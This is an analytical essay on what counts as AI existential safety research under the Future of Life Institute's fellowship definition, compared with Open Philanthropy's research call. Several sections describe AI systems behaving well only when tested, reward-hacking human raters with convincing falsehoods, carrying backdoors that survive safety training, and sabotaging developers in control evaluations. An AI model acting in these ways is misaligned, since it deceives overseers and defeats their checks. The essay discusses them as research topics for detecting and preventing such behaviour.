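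The fellowship application is a bigger obstacle than the definition, because FLI asks applicants to explain why their work would reduce the existential risk of advanced AI. A student who wants to estimate the risk, and is open to finding it negligible, could answer that better estimates help people direct their efforts. A student already convinced that the risk is negligible would struggle to answer honestly. That student would have little chance of getting a fellowship to write the paper, even though the paper could qualify under the definition.

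### Properties and ways to measure them

FLI's second example requires a researcher to specify a property concretely, show that it significantly raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe, and provide a way to measure it. Carlsmith's report specifies three properties concretely and argues that they significantly affect the probability of catastrophe, but it proposes no tests for them.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* lists "situational awareness" as a precondition of the danger, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Such a system could behave well while people are checking it and then misbehave in use. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions when they were being monitored.

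A researcher could collect equal numbers of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, remove the obvious labels, and ask an AI system to tell them apart. Guessing would give about 50% correct, so a score well above that would be evidence that the system can recognize tests. To learn whether this awareness is dangerous, the researcher would also need to compare how the system behaves when it classifies a situation as a test and when it classifies it as real use. If it behaved equally well in both cases, the awareness might be harmless.

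A clear difference in behaviour would be relevant to Carlsmith's third step, because a system that hides its faults during testing is more likely to look attractive to deploy. An applicant could use an argument like his to explain why hiding faults matters, and the experiment to find out which systems do it. Even a clear difference would not be enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

An AI system may score better on a safety measure because it has become more capable in general, which could make other dangers worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika examined this problem in anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a system has seen before. They plotted models' performance at this task against their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More accurate models tended to detect anomalies better, though some methods improved detection without much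 gain in accuracy. They recommend measuring both safety and general ability.

They also describe a measure of reliability that counts "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. The formula is easy to apply to small errors that researchers can observe many times. But a system with four nines fails only about once in 10,000 attempts, so confirming even that level takes a lot of testing, and nobody can run trials until an existential catastrophe occurs. Researchers have to measure something that comes earlier, such as deception in a controlled setting, and then argue that it predicts the larger failure.

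FLI also names benchmarks as an example of technical work, so a project of this kind might qualify under either part of the definition.

### International agreements

The first part of the definition is awkward to apply to research on treaties. *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, the Future of Life Institute's call for a separate governance fellowship, cites a 2023 paper on arms control by Vaynman and Volpe. It gives the paper as an example of the argument that agreements on military AI are unlikely because military systems will probably be indistinguishable from civilian ones.

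That argument does not by itself explain how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The paper could add that if states can't verify an agreement, they may race to deploy AI and neglect safety, and the race may end in a permanent loss of control. It would then have a fair claim to qualify under the first part.

FLI asks which types of *research* could minimize existential risk, so a paper that only recommended a treaty would not answer the question, however much the treaty might reduce the risk. The paper could come closer by identifying a technical problem that stands in the way of a treaty, such as how inspectors could tell what a data centre is being used for, and arguing that solving it would make an effective treaty possible.

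The governance fellowship requires no such additions. FLI defines the fellowship's subject as "risk reduction in US-China relations in AI" and does not mention existential catastrophe. Students can investigate how to prevent races in which countries cut corners on safety, or which treaties, standards and institutions would suit the United States and China. They can also draw lessons from other technologies. FLI cites Ding (2024), who found that contacts between scientists influenced whether the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals.

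The Future of Life Institute supports PhD students in US-China AI governance on the same financial terms as students in AI existential safety, and has named five governance fellows in the classes of 2025 and 2026. One doctoral project, described on the Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* page, uses international relations theory and sociology to compare how the United States, China and other states use AI to pursue status and legitimacy. The findings may bear on international stability, but the description includes no analysis of an existential catastrophe, so the project would probably not qualify under the first part of the definition.

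The separate fellowship suggests that FLI did not expect its original definition to attract enough governance research, or did not consider governance research a good fit for it. FLI also names "AI Governance and Existential Safety" as two areas in its overview of the fellowships. The first part of the definition still includes governance, because it opens with "Research" rather than "Technical research". The new fellowship does not cover all the governance research that the definition leaves out. It is limited to US-China relations, though students may examine how third countries could reduce the risks of that rivalry. A thesis on an AI agreement among European states would fit neither programme if it had no bearing on US-China relations and contained no argument about existential catastrophe.

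## Technical research to reduce the risk

The second part of the Future of Life Institute's definition covers technical research that "could, if successful, assist humanity" in reducing the existential risk from highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels". This part does not include the words "most probable", so a student who wants to build a safeguard has to show only that it would help make the total risk very small, not that it protects against one of the most likely catastrophes.

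The phrase "if successful" means that a reviewer should assume the project works and judge what would follow. The chance of success does not affect eligibility, which suits PhD students, since few of them know at the start whether their idea will work. Success has to mean the result the project sets out to achieve. If applicants could define it however they liked, any topic would qualify, because even a student with a faster way to label photographs could define success as making all AI safe. That project's actual aim is faster labelling, which would not change existential risk.

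The definition is less clear about whether people must use the result for the research to succeed. For example, a new training method might remove every dangerous objective but double the cost of building a system, so that no company adopts it. Read literally, "assist humanity" requires only that the research give people something they could use. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is more explicit in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical AI safety research. For entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, the grant-maker prefers ideas with some chance of matching current methods on computing costs, but remains open to more expensive ones.

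The word "assist" allows for partial contributions, which is reasonable because no single thesis will make AI safe. "Extremely low levels" is much more demanding, though FLI gives no figure. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% risk of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10%, with six percentage points from misaligned objectives (AI systems with goals that differ from what people want), three from systems that attackers steal or sabotage, and one from other causes. These figures are invented, and they leave out overlap between causes so that the points add up. A stolen system, for example, could also have misaligned objectives.

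If successful, one project would completely solve the problem of misaligned objectives. Another would produce a method that can reduce this part of the risk from six points to five at most.

| Cause | Risk now | After the complete solution | After the partial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned objectives | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Stolen or sabotaged systems | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10% | 4% | 9% |

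On a loose reading, anything that lowers the total risk assists humanity, so both projects qualify. Gilgallon's 2021 paraphrase came close to this reading, but FLI would not have needed the words "extremely low levels" if it had meant that.

The strictest reading requires a project to reduce the risk to extremely low levels on its own. Neither project does, since 4% is still a large risk. Even a perfect defence against theft and sabotage would fail, because it would leave a 7% risk, yet FLI names cybersecurity as an example of what it wants. So FLI is very unlikely to have meant this either.

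Under a more sensible strict reading, a result qualifies if it could be part of a set of results that together make the risk extremely low. The complete solution qualifies because adding a perfect defence against theft and sabotage would bring the total risk down to 1%, and further work might remove most of the rest. The partial method does not qualify by itself, because 5% would remain even if people dealt with every other cause. It could still qualify if its inventor showed that it combines with other methods, such as five more that each remove another percentage point.

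The chance of success can reverse the ranking of the two projects. If the complete solution has a 2% chance of working and the partial method a 60% chance, their expected reductions are 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 points and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 points. A funder that wanted the largest expected reduction would choose the partial method. The definition does not prevent FLI from considering the chance of success when it chooses among eligible applicants. For new approaches to superintelligence, Open Philanthropy required applicants to explain why the work would reduce risk "if it goes well", and also to make a strong case that its central problems were tractable.

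Researchers still have a reason to aim for very low risk. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) warns that many techniques for making near-human-level AI safe will probably fail on more capable systems, because most depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. A method that removes one point of risk today might remove none later, but a method that works for only a few years could give researchers time to find a better one.

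### Interpretability: repairing faults and predicting behaviour

FLI counts interpretability research as AI existential safety research only "to the extent that" it helps people analyse whether a system's future behaviour, possibly in situations unlike those it has already encountered, could cause existential catastrophes.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of interpretability: repairing known faults, detecting bad reasoning behind answers that look right, and predicting failures before they happen. One of its examples of repair is a system that assesses knee arthritis from X-rays using concepts chosen by medical experts. The system's performance improved significantly when experts corrected its predictions. This is useful for debugging a medical product, but it would not qualify under FLI's example because it does not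 help anyone judge whether an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe.

Debugging may not lead to prediction, because someone who has found the component behind a behaviour may still not know what that component will do elsewhere. As evidence, Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find a feature linked to refusing requests. The researchers found the feature in text formatted as chat, but it failed to generalize when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

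Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested prediction directly. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first *j* positions of a string of length *n*. A model could learn either of two rules:

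- the counting rule, under which a string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*);
- the nesting rule, which also requires *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position, so that no bracket closes before another has opened.

The string "(())" is valid under both the counting rule and the nesting rule, while "(()" is valid under neither. The researchers trained the models only on strings like these, where the rules agree, then tested them on strings such as "))((", which are valid only under the counting rule.

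All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their answers to new strings differed. Some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first bracket. Nobody could have distinguished these groups by their answers to familiar strings.

Li and colleagues could often tell the models apart by examining their internals. Transformers have components called attention heads, which determine how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. In some models, a head reliably distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models in which a head did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings.

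The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. This made some of these models worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings and others better, so in the models that improved, the pattern had predicted a rule that it was suppressing. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so testing on those strings alone would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered.

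FLI asks for this kind of prediction, although misjudged brackets are harmless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used artificial tasks with known rules, that they compared hundreds of models, and that individual heads matter less in larger models. A student proposing a similar experiment would have to explain how the method could extend to large systems and dangerous behaviour.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal features that cause a language model's answers to predict whether those answers will be correct, on tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, this worked better than using features chosen without regard to their causal role. Huang and colleagues were predicting whether answers were correct, whereas Li and colleagues, in the bracket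 experiment, were predicting which rule each of many models would follow. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the bracket experiment, where some heads worked against the rule they predicted.

Correctness is also a poor indicator of danger, because a system that pursues a harmful goal skilfully may get most of its answers right. In its guide, Open Philanthropy similarly prefers studies of models that competently pursue goals their developers tried to forbid to studies of models that make mistakes, because it expects mistakes to become rarer as AI improves.

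### Verification: a flight system and an AI agent

A formal proof can cover every input in a given range, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues verified a neural network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They used a solver, a program that checks whether any input can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the solver proves that no input makes the network give a forbidden instruction, the network is safe in that respect. Verifying neural networks this way is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

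Verifying this network helps prevent plane crashes, but FLI does not automatically count work on non-existential catastrophes. The network's task is also narrow. Engineers can describe the situations it could face by the positions and movements of the aircraft, and can state precisely what it must never advise.

This is much harder to do for an AI agent, a language model that acts on its own by, for example, running programs or sending messages. Nobody can list all the situations it might meet, and there is no agreed formula for "does not try to gain power over people". According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to language models because they behave partly at random and work in natural language. Researchers have built monitors that check an agent's conduct against each rule within milliseconds, and others that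 warn of a violation tens of seconds before it happens. These monitors are useful safeguards, but they fall far short of a proof about everything an agent might do.

Research on verifying agents therefore fits FLI's condition better than research on verifying flight systems, even though people can prove much less about agents. A student could still begin with the collision-avoidance network if they aimed to develop a method that would work for much larger systems.

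Researchers can also estimate the probability of a failure that they cannot rule out by proof or find by testing. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, ten million random tests have about a 99% chance of missing it. Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate such small probabilities. One extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and the other sampled the inputs most likely to cause the behaviour. The sampling method did better. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to extend this work, and still hoped that extrapolation would work for behaviour too rare for sampling to find.

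### Objectives that do not reward deception

FLI's second technical example is research to ensure that AI systems do not have objectives that encourage "existentially risky behavior", such as deceiving human overseers or amassing resources. Developers can create such objectives by accident. For example, they often train language models to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss errors, this training can reward a convincing falsehood as much as the truth.

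Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model can answer 70% of questions correctly and that raters give one point for each answer that looks right. If the model answers "I don't know" to the other 30%, it earns an average of 0.7 points per question. If it instead gives convincing made-up answers to those questions and raters catch half of them, it earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so training will favour deception.

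The developers could subtract points for each falsehood the raters catch. If raters catch a share *q* of them, the penalty has to exceed (1 − *q*)/*q* points for lying to lower the model's score on average. That is one point when they catch half, but nine when they catch only a tenth. As a model gets better at fooling people, the necessary penalty grows, and raters catch fewer falsehoods to which it can be applied.

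Open Philanthropy calls this problem "reward hacking of human oversight". Its guide cites Saunders and colleagues, who found that raters overlooked many errors, some of them critical, in text written by models. It also cites preliminary evidence from two other groups that training can teach models to exploit raters' blind spots. Open Philanthropy asked for more realistic experiments, and was interested in what such models do later, when there is no reward to gain. Such an experiment would show that an objective encourages deception, but FLI's example is research to ensure that objectives don't, so a student would have a stronger case for a project that also tried to fix the problem.

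Other safety research assumes that a system may already have bad objectives and tries to limit the damage. In a control evaluation, one team makes an AI system try to sabotage its developers without getting caught, while another team tries to get useful work out of the system or at least detect the sabotage. This work does not change the system's objectives, so it does not match FLI's example. It can still qualify, because FLI's five examples are only illustrations, and a reliable way to contain misaligned systems could greatly reduce the risk.

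### Mathematical formalisms

A formalism is a precise mathematical language for stating and proving claims. As with interpretability, FLI includes the analysis only "to the extent that" it is relevant for "predicting and mitigating" the existential catastrophes that advanced AI could cause.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attempts to describe the limits of verification mathematically. It represents an AI system's behaviour as a finite string of zeros and ones, and a safety policy as a condition that the string either meets or fails. Verifying the behaviour means proving that the string meets the condition. The paper then considers the string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million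 coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself.

The paper analyses the limits of verification in terms of how much information a system's behaviour contains, whereas people usually attribute them to practical obstacles, such as the huge number of environments a system might meet. A limit on information would remain even if computers became much faster.

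Whether such work qualifies depends on its use. A student could apply the same mathematics to checking that payroll software follows company policy, and FLI would have no reason to fund it. If the student used it to learn which safety guarantees not to rely on before giving an AI system control of something important, the work would help predict catastrophes. FLI also asks for help in mitigating them, so an impossibility proof needs some practical consequence. This paper discusses what its results imply for designing verifiable AI systems.

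### The cybersecurity of advanced AI

An attacker could steal a model and remove its safeguards, or tamper with its training so that it behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. Researchers have built models with these hidden triggers, called backdoors, and Open Philanthropy cites two groups whose backdoors survived safety training.

FLI's example covers threats to the "integrity" of advanced AI technology. Security specialists often use "integrity" only for protection against tampering, and "confidentiality" for protection against theft. The broader, ordinary meaning of "integrity" is more plausible here, because it would be odd for FLI to leave out theft.

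This example lacks the qualifier "to the extent that", so taken alone, it could include protecting a shop's customer-service chatbot from hackers, if the chatbot used advanced AI. But the example illustrates research that could help reduce existential risk to extremely low levels, and applicants still have to explain how their work would do that.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The agenda proposes proofs about the computer systems around an AI agent. For example, engineers might prove that the agent can operate only within approved systems, or that the software always enforces limits on what data may leave, without having to predict everything the agent might do. The agenda suggests that AI coding agents could make such proofs easy enough to produce for widespread use.

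The ranking is a judgement about what matters, not evidence that these proofs would stop a dangerous system. An agent confined to approved software could still harm people through permitted actions, such as sending its operators misleading messages. The proposal guards against attacks by the AI agent as well as attacks on it. FLI's cybersecurity example covers only attacks on AI technology, so a project on confining agents would have to qualify under the general wording.

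### Known problems and benchmarks

FLI's last example covers solving problems that research under the first part of the definition has found important. A problem doesn't qualify just because a survey lists it as open. For example, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists the difficulty of scaling up verification as an open problem, but a student who wanted to solve it would also need an argument, from that survey or elsewhere, that a solution would reduce existential risk.

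FLI also accepts benchmarks that make it easier to work on these problems. A benchmark gives researchers a shared set of tasks and a way to score the results. Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks with tasks that a good method should be able to solve. The 270 bracket models could become a simple benchmark of this kind. Researchers already know which rule each model follows, so they could use competing methods to examine the models on familiar strings, then score how well each method predicts the models' answers on new ones.

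A benchmark can also lead people to chase a higher score without learning much. In its guide, Open Philanthropy discouraged small changes to existing interpretability methods that only improve scores on established measures. For FLI, a benchmark's designer would need to show that a better score means progress on a problem that matters for existential risk.

### Open Philanthropy's list of topics

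FLI judges research mainly by its purpose, and its examples illustrate what might serve that purpose. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call, on which it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. It marked its favourite areas with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger.

The list made it easier for applicants to see whether they fitted. In one area, activation monitoring, researchers look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's internal activity. In its guide, Open Philanthropy told applicants to compare their methods with strong alternatives, such as training the model itself to recognize the behaviour. A student could check a plan against this instruction before writing a proposal. FLI gives applicants no such specifications.

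Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a statement of only 300 words. It wanted people to have "a low bar" for sending one and aimed to reply within two weeks. A later version of the call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), kept the form open for three months after the deadline, mainly for applicants Open Philanthropy had asked to revise and resubmit. These applicants could learn that a proposal was off target before spending much time on it.

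A list is less helpful to someone with an unusual idea. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas but gave priority to work within them. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim to have found the most important topics. Under FLI's definition, a new topic can qualify on the same terms as a popular one.

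Open Philanthropy had already made much of the case for each area it listed, although it said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its motivations. For instance, under the theory of how neural networks learn, it included the gap between the performance mathematicians can guarantee and the performance networks achieve in practice. Open Philanthropy conceded that this wasn't directly related to risks from powerful AI, but thought studying it might lead to better theories of how networks behave in unfamiliar situations. An applicant proposing the same topic to FLI would have to make that argument themselves.

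Reviewers can check specific criteria more consistently than they can judge a broad argument. For example, for research on removing dangerous knowledge from a model, Open Philanthropy required a test in which opponents with full access to the model try to recover it. But a project could meet every criterion and still do little to reduce the risk. FLI's reviewers have to consider directly how much a project would reduce the risk. This means judging arguments about any technical topic an applicant chooses, which may give an advantage to applicants who write persuasively.

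Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty with its more open-ended areas: new approaches to superintelligence, the nature of agency and more transparent types of model. It warned that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals" in these areas. It set a high bar for all three and encouraged applicants with other options to choose a different area. FLI's definition allows all of these topics without a similar warning.

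A detailed list also takes a lot of work to write and keep current. *Coefficient Giving*, a page by the AI safety training programme MATS about placements with the grant-maker of that name (formerly Open Philanthropy), mentions writing a section of a future call as one possible task. This usually involves "time-intensive literature reviews" and gathering opinions from many people outside the organization. Open Philanthropy expected its priorities to change, and its guide now begins with a note that some of the content may be outdated.

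FLI's definition has needed little updating because it names broad kinds of research and few specific methods. That suits a fellowship that pays for five years of a PhD, during which the most promising methods may change several times. Open Philanthropy usually expected the projects it funded to last between six months and two years, so its list did not have to stay current for as long.

An applicant to FLI could also use the list of technical problems in Open Philanthropy's call. Open Philanthropy argues that once AI surpasses human abilities, preventing undesired behaviour will become a matter of existential importance, and it lists problems whose solutions might help. This is close to FLI's example of a list of problems under the first part of the definition. A student could therefore choose one of those problems, adapt Open Philanthropy's argument for it, and propose to solve it under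 the second part.

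## Work that does not automatically count

The Future of Life Institute does not "automatically" count work on reducing self-driving car crashes or racial discrimination in predictions of reoffending as AI existential safety research, because these harms are not existential catastrophes. It also does not automatically count work that makes AI systems more competent in general. Its examples are better generative modelling, which means producing text, images or other data that resemble a system's training data, and agents that can optimize objectives in partially observable environments, such as a poker game where players can't see each other's cards.

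### The coherent-plan exception

Under the coherent-plan exception, either kind of work can still qualify if it is part of a plan that both extends the result beyond cars or courtrooms and uses the extended result to reduce existential risk. Extending a collision-avoidance method to ships and drones meets only the first condition.

Suppose a student trains a car's vision system to notice when a scene is unlike anything in its training data and to hand control back to the driver. If the student's aim is road safety, this does not count as AI existential safety research. Another student runs the same experiment with the same code because she wants a warning signal that works in any neural network. She plans to repeat it on a language model, then on an AI agent facing unfamiliar tasks in which a mistake could do serious damage, and she will drop the approach if the signal disappears in larger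 models. Her work counts, including the first experiment on the car's vision system.

A funder has reason to treat identical experiments differently when only one is part of a plan. It has to choose before there are any results, and a PhD fellowship pays for five years of work. The plan is the best evidence available of what the student will do after the first experiment. Once both students publish, though, anyone can generalize either result, and existential risk doesn't depend on what the students had in mind. FLI requires only that the work be part of a plan, so a student could contribute one piece to a plan that a supervisor or research group already has.

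The Future of Life Institute does not name anyone to judge whether a plan is coherent, and neither its definition nor its current call lists criteria. For a fellowship, whoever reviews the application decides, based on a short research statement. This gives applicants an incentive to present their work as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting progress in AI capabilities as progress in safety. One cause they give is that researchers describe their work in terms of safety to appeal to grant-makers. Another is "safety by association", where people accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. If they are right, a reviewer might find the same plan more coherent from a well-known safety group than from a robotics department. They don't measure how common either practice is.

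According to the text, a well-written proposal is not enough, because researchers have to carry out the work as part of the plan. But FLI has mostly the proposal to judge by when it makes the award, and the fellow's brief yearly progress reports afterwards. Those reports could show that a student had abandoned the plan, but probably not that a student had spent five years working on cars and added a paragraph about existential risk.

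A reviewer could ask what the applicant would do differently without the plan. If every experiment, model and measurement would stay the same, the plan only describes work the applicant wanted to do anyway. The student with the warning signal passes this test because she commits to language models in her plan and states which result would make her stop.

### The dispute over present-day harms

The main reason to exclude lesser harms is that money is scarce, and a fund for existential safety can spend it on work that has no other backer. Car makers already have commercial reasons to prevent collisions, so a few fellowships would add little. Algorithmic discrimination is less profitable to fix, but it has also attracted researchers. Critch scored the neglect of fairness research at 7 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 2 by 2030.

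*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how researchers divide their attention, although it argues for a broader conception of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers.

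Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, or about 14%. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safe AI as a need, or had results that applied only to one narrow domain. The last rule resembles FLI's requirement that results generalize, but they did not ask whether a result was relevant to existential risk.

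The 383 papers fell into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that perform badly when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward signal or resist correction, and it included a few papers directly about existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce some risk.

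Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older safety work of fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that treating it as a project about existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, mislead the public into thinking that AI safety is only about extreme scenarios, and lead people who doubt those scenarios to resist safety measures.

The search terms may account for some of the breadth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found. In statistics, "robust" often describes methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for it will bring in many papers on noise and outliers. The review also leaves out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. They acknowledge these gaps. Their count is therefore good evidence about peer-reviewed research up to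 late 2023 but weaker evidence about the whole field. Even so, if very few peer-reviewed papers dealt with existential risk, that is at least as strong an argument for a dedicated fund as for a broader definition of safety.

FLI also avoids part of their criticism by defining "AI existential safety" rather than "AI safety". An engineer who works on collisions can call the work AI safety and still accept that it falls outside this fellowship. In its later wording, FLI calls such work valuable.

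Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised a different objection in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science in 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which treats an AI system as one part of the institutions and social arrangements around it. In a passage quoted in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), they wrote that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. In their view, making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values.

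This objection implies that technical work alone may fail even against the largest risks, so it is more than a request to share the money. In FLI's own example of recidivism prediction, a sociotechnical researcher might study why judges defer to a risk score, whether a defendant can challenge it, and who gains when a court relies on it. Similar questions would arise if a government handed more important decisions to a more capable system. A study of deference in courts could therefore help explain how people might gradually lose control of their institutions. To qualify under the first part of FLI's definition, its author would still have to explain how that loss could become permanent and drastic.

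Albergotti, then technology editor at Semafor, collected replies from people who want to keep the fields apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, said that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". He wanted one name for preventing AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks use it fairly when granting loans. FLI's Anthony Aguirre also asked for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Albergotti compared a single field covering every harm to a workplace safety agency that also had to police discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

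Nelson answered that AI safety had always been a broad term, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent human extinction, but he offered no evidence of that motive. Both were arguing about who may use the word "safety". FLI largely settles that question for its own fellowships by using a separate name, "AI existential safety". The research may still overlap, because the same tool might help prevent both unfair loans and human extinction.

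When Critch and Krueger named the subject, they wrote that many principles of existential safety have "present-day analogues in safety and ethics" and could lead to fruitful collaboration. The Edinburgh Futures Institute goes further and claims that interdisciplinary teams in responsible AI developed almost all of the most effective safety tools. It cites algorithmic auditing and red-teaming, a practice the teams adapted from cybersecurity in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. "Almost all" is hard to verify, but the two examples show that methods for finding ordinary harms can be useful elsewhere.

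However, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom collaborate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 83.1% homophily, a measure of how strongly people or papers connect with others of their own kind. The links between the fields depended on a few authors and papers, and removing even a small number of them made the network much more segregated. Lazar had tried to bring the fields together by co-organizing a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), AI safety researchers talked there with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. FLI's exception allows such collaboration, but the applicant must explain the connection.

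Critics also say that attention to existential risk distracts from harms AI is causing now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

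Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also fund work on both current and future problems. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society, not only executives, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on existential risk. Uuk, a co-author, works for FLI, so the paper is not disinterested, but readers can check its arguments for themselves.

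The replies concern public debate, but fellowship places are limited, and one that goes to a student of deception in AI cannot also go to a student of discrimination. However, FLI announced the money for reducing existential risk, so the fellowships did not take funds from an existing budget for fairness research. The more plausible drawback is that the stipend attracts some talented students who would otherwise have worked on present harms.

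Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that present-day fixes won't work on superintelligent systems. She points to aviation, where early inspections developed into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from failures over several decades. Visible short-term benefits could also help sustain investment against existential risks. But the aviation industry could learn from crashes because it survived them, which would not be possible with an existential catastrophe. Smaller failures are useful only to the extent that they resemble the large one, and an applicant using the coherent-plan exception has to argue that they do.

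### A study of bias that also finds hidden objectives

Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applicants. The model's explanations cite experience and qualifications, but when a student changes only the names on the CVs, the rankings change. The student then finds a feature in the model's internal activity that tracks the applicant's race, alters only that feature, and runs the model again. If the ranking changes but the stated reasons stay the same, the student has found an influence that is missing from the model's explanation.

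A hidden objective would also be an influence missing from the explanation. To test whether the method detects one, the student could take 20 models and toss a coin for each. If the coin lands heads, the student trains the model to favour one supplier's products while giving other reasons for its choices. The student leaves the other models unchanged. A colleague who doesn't know the coin results then uses the method to decide which models have the planted objective. Someone guessing would get 17 or more right about once in 800 tries, so a score of 17 would be good evidence that the method works on objectives of this kind.

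FLI could receive three proposals that all begin with the CV experiment. In the first, the student wants fairer hiring and plans to spend the remaining years on other hiring tools. The project is worthwhile, but FLI excludes it by default. The second adds only a closing sentence about how the method might someday reveal dangerous goals, which shouldn't change the decision because the research is the same. The third is a coherent plan to start with bias, because swapping names provides an independent check on the method, and then move on to planted objectives and larger models.

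The third student might not need the exception, because a reliable detector of hidden objectives would fit FLI's example of interpretability research. The plan's weak point is generalizing from planted objectives to ones that arise by accident. A model that develops a goal during ordinary training may represent it differently from a goal that a student put there, so 17 correct answers out of 20 might be weak evidence that the detector would work in the dangerous case. A good plan would address this, for example by testing several ways of planting objectives and checking whether a method tuned on some of them finds the others.

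Despite the exclusion of social harms, the Future of Life Institute lists papers on the subject among its fellows' results.

### Why a safety fund excludes general competence

FLI probably excludes work on general competence because companies profit from more competent AI and already pay for it. The AI Index for 2024, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, reported that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. That is about a thousand times the $25 million of FLI's 2021 grant programme. A few fellowships in generative modelling would add little, and if they did make a difference, they might bring dangerous systems closer.

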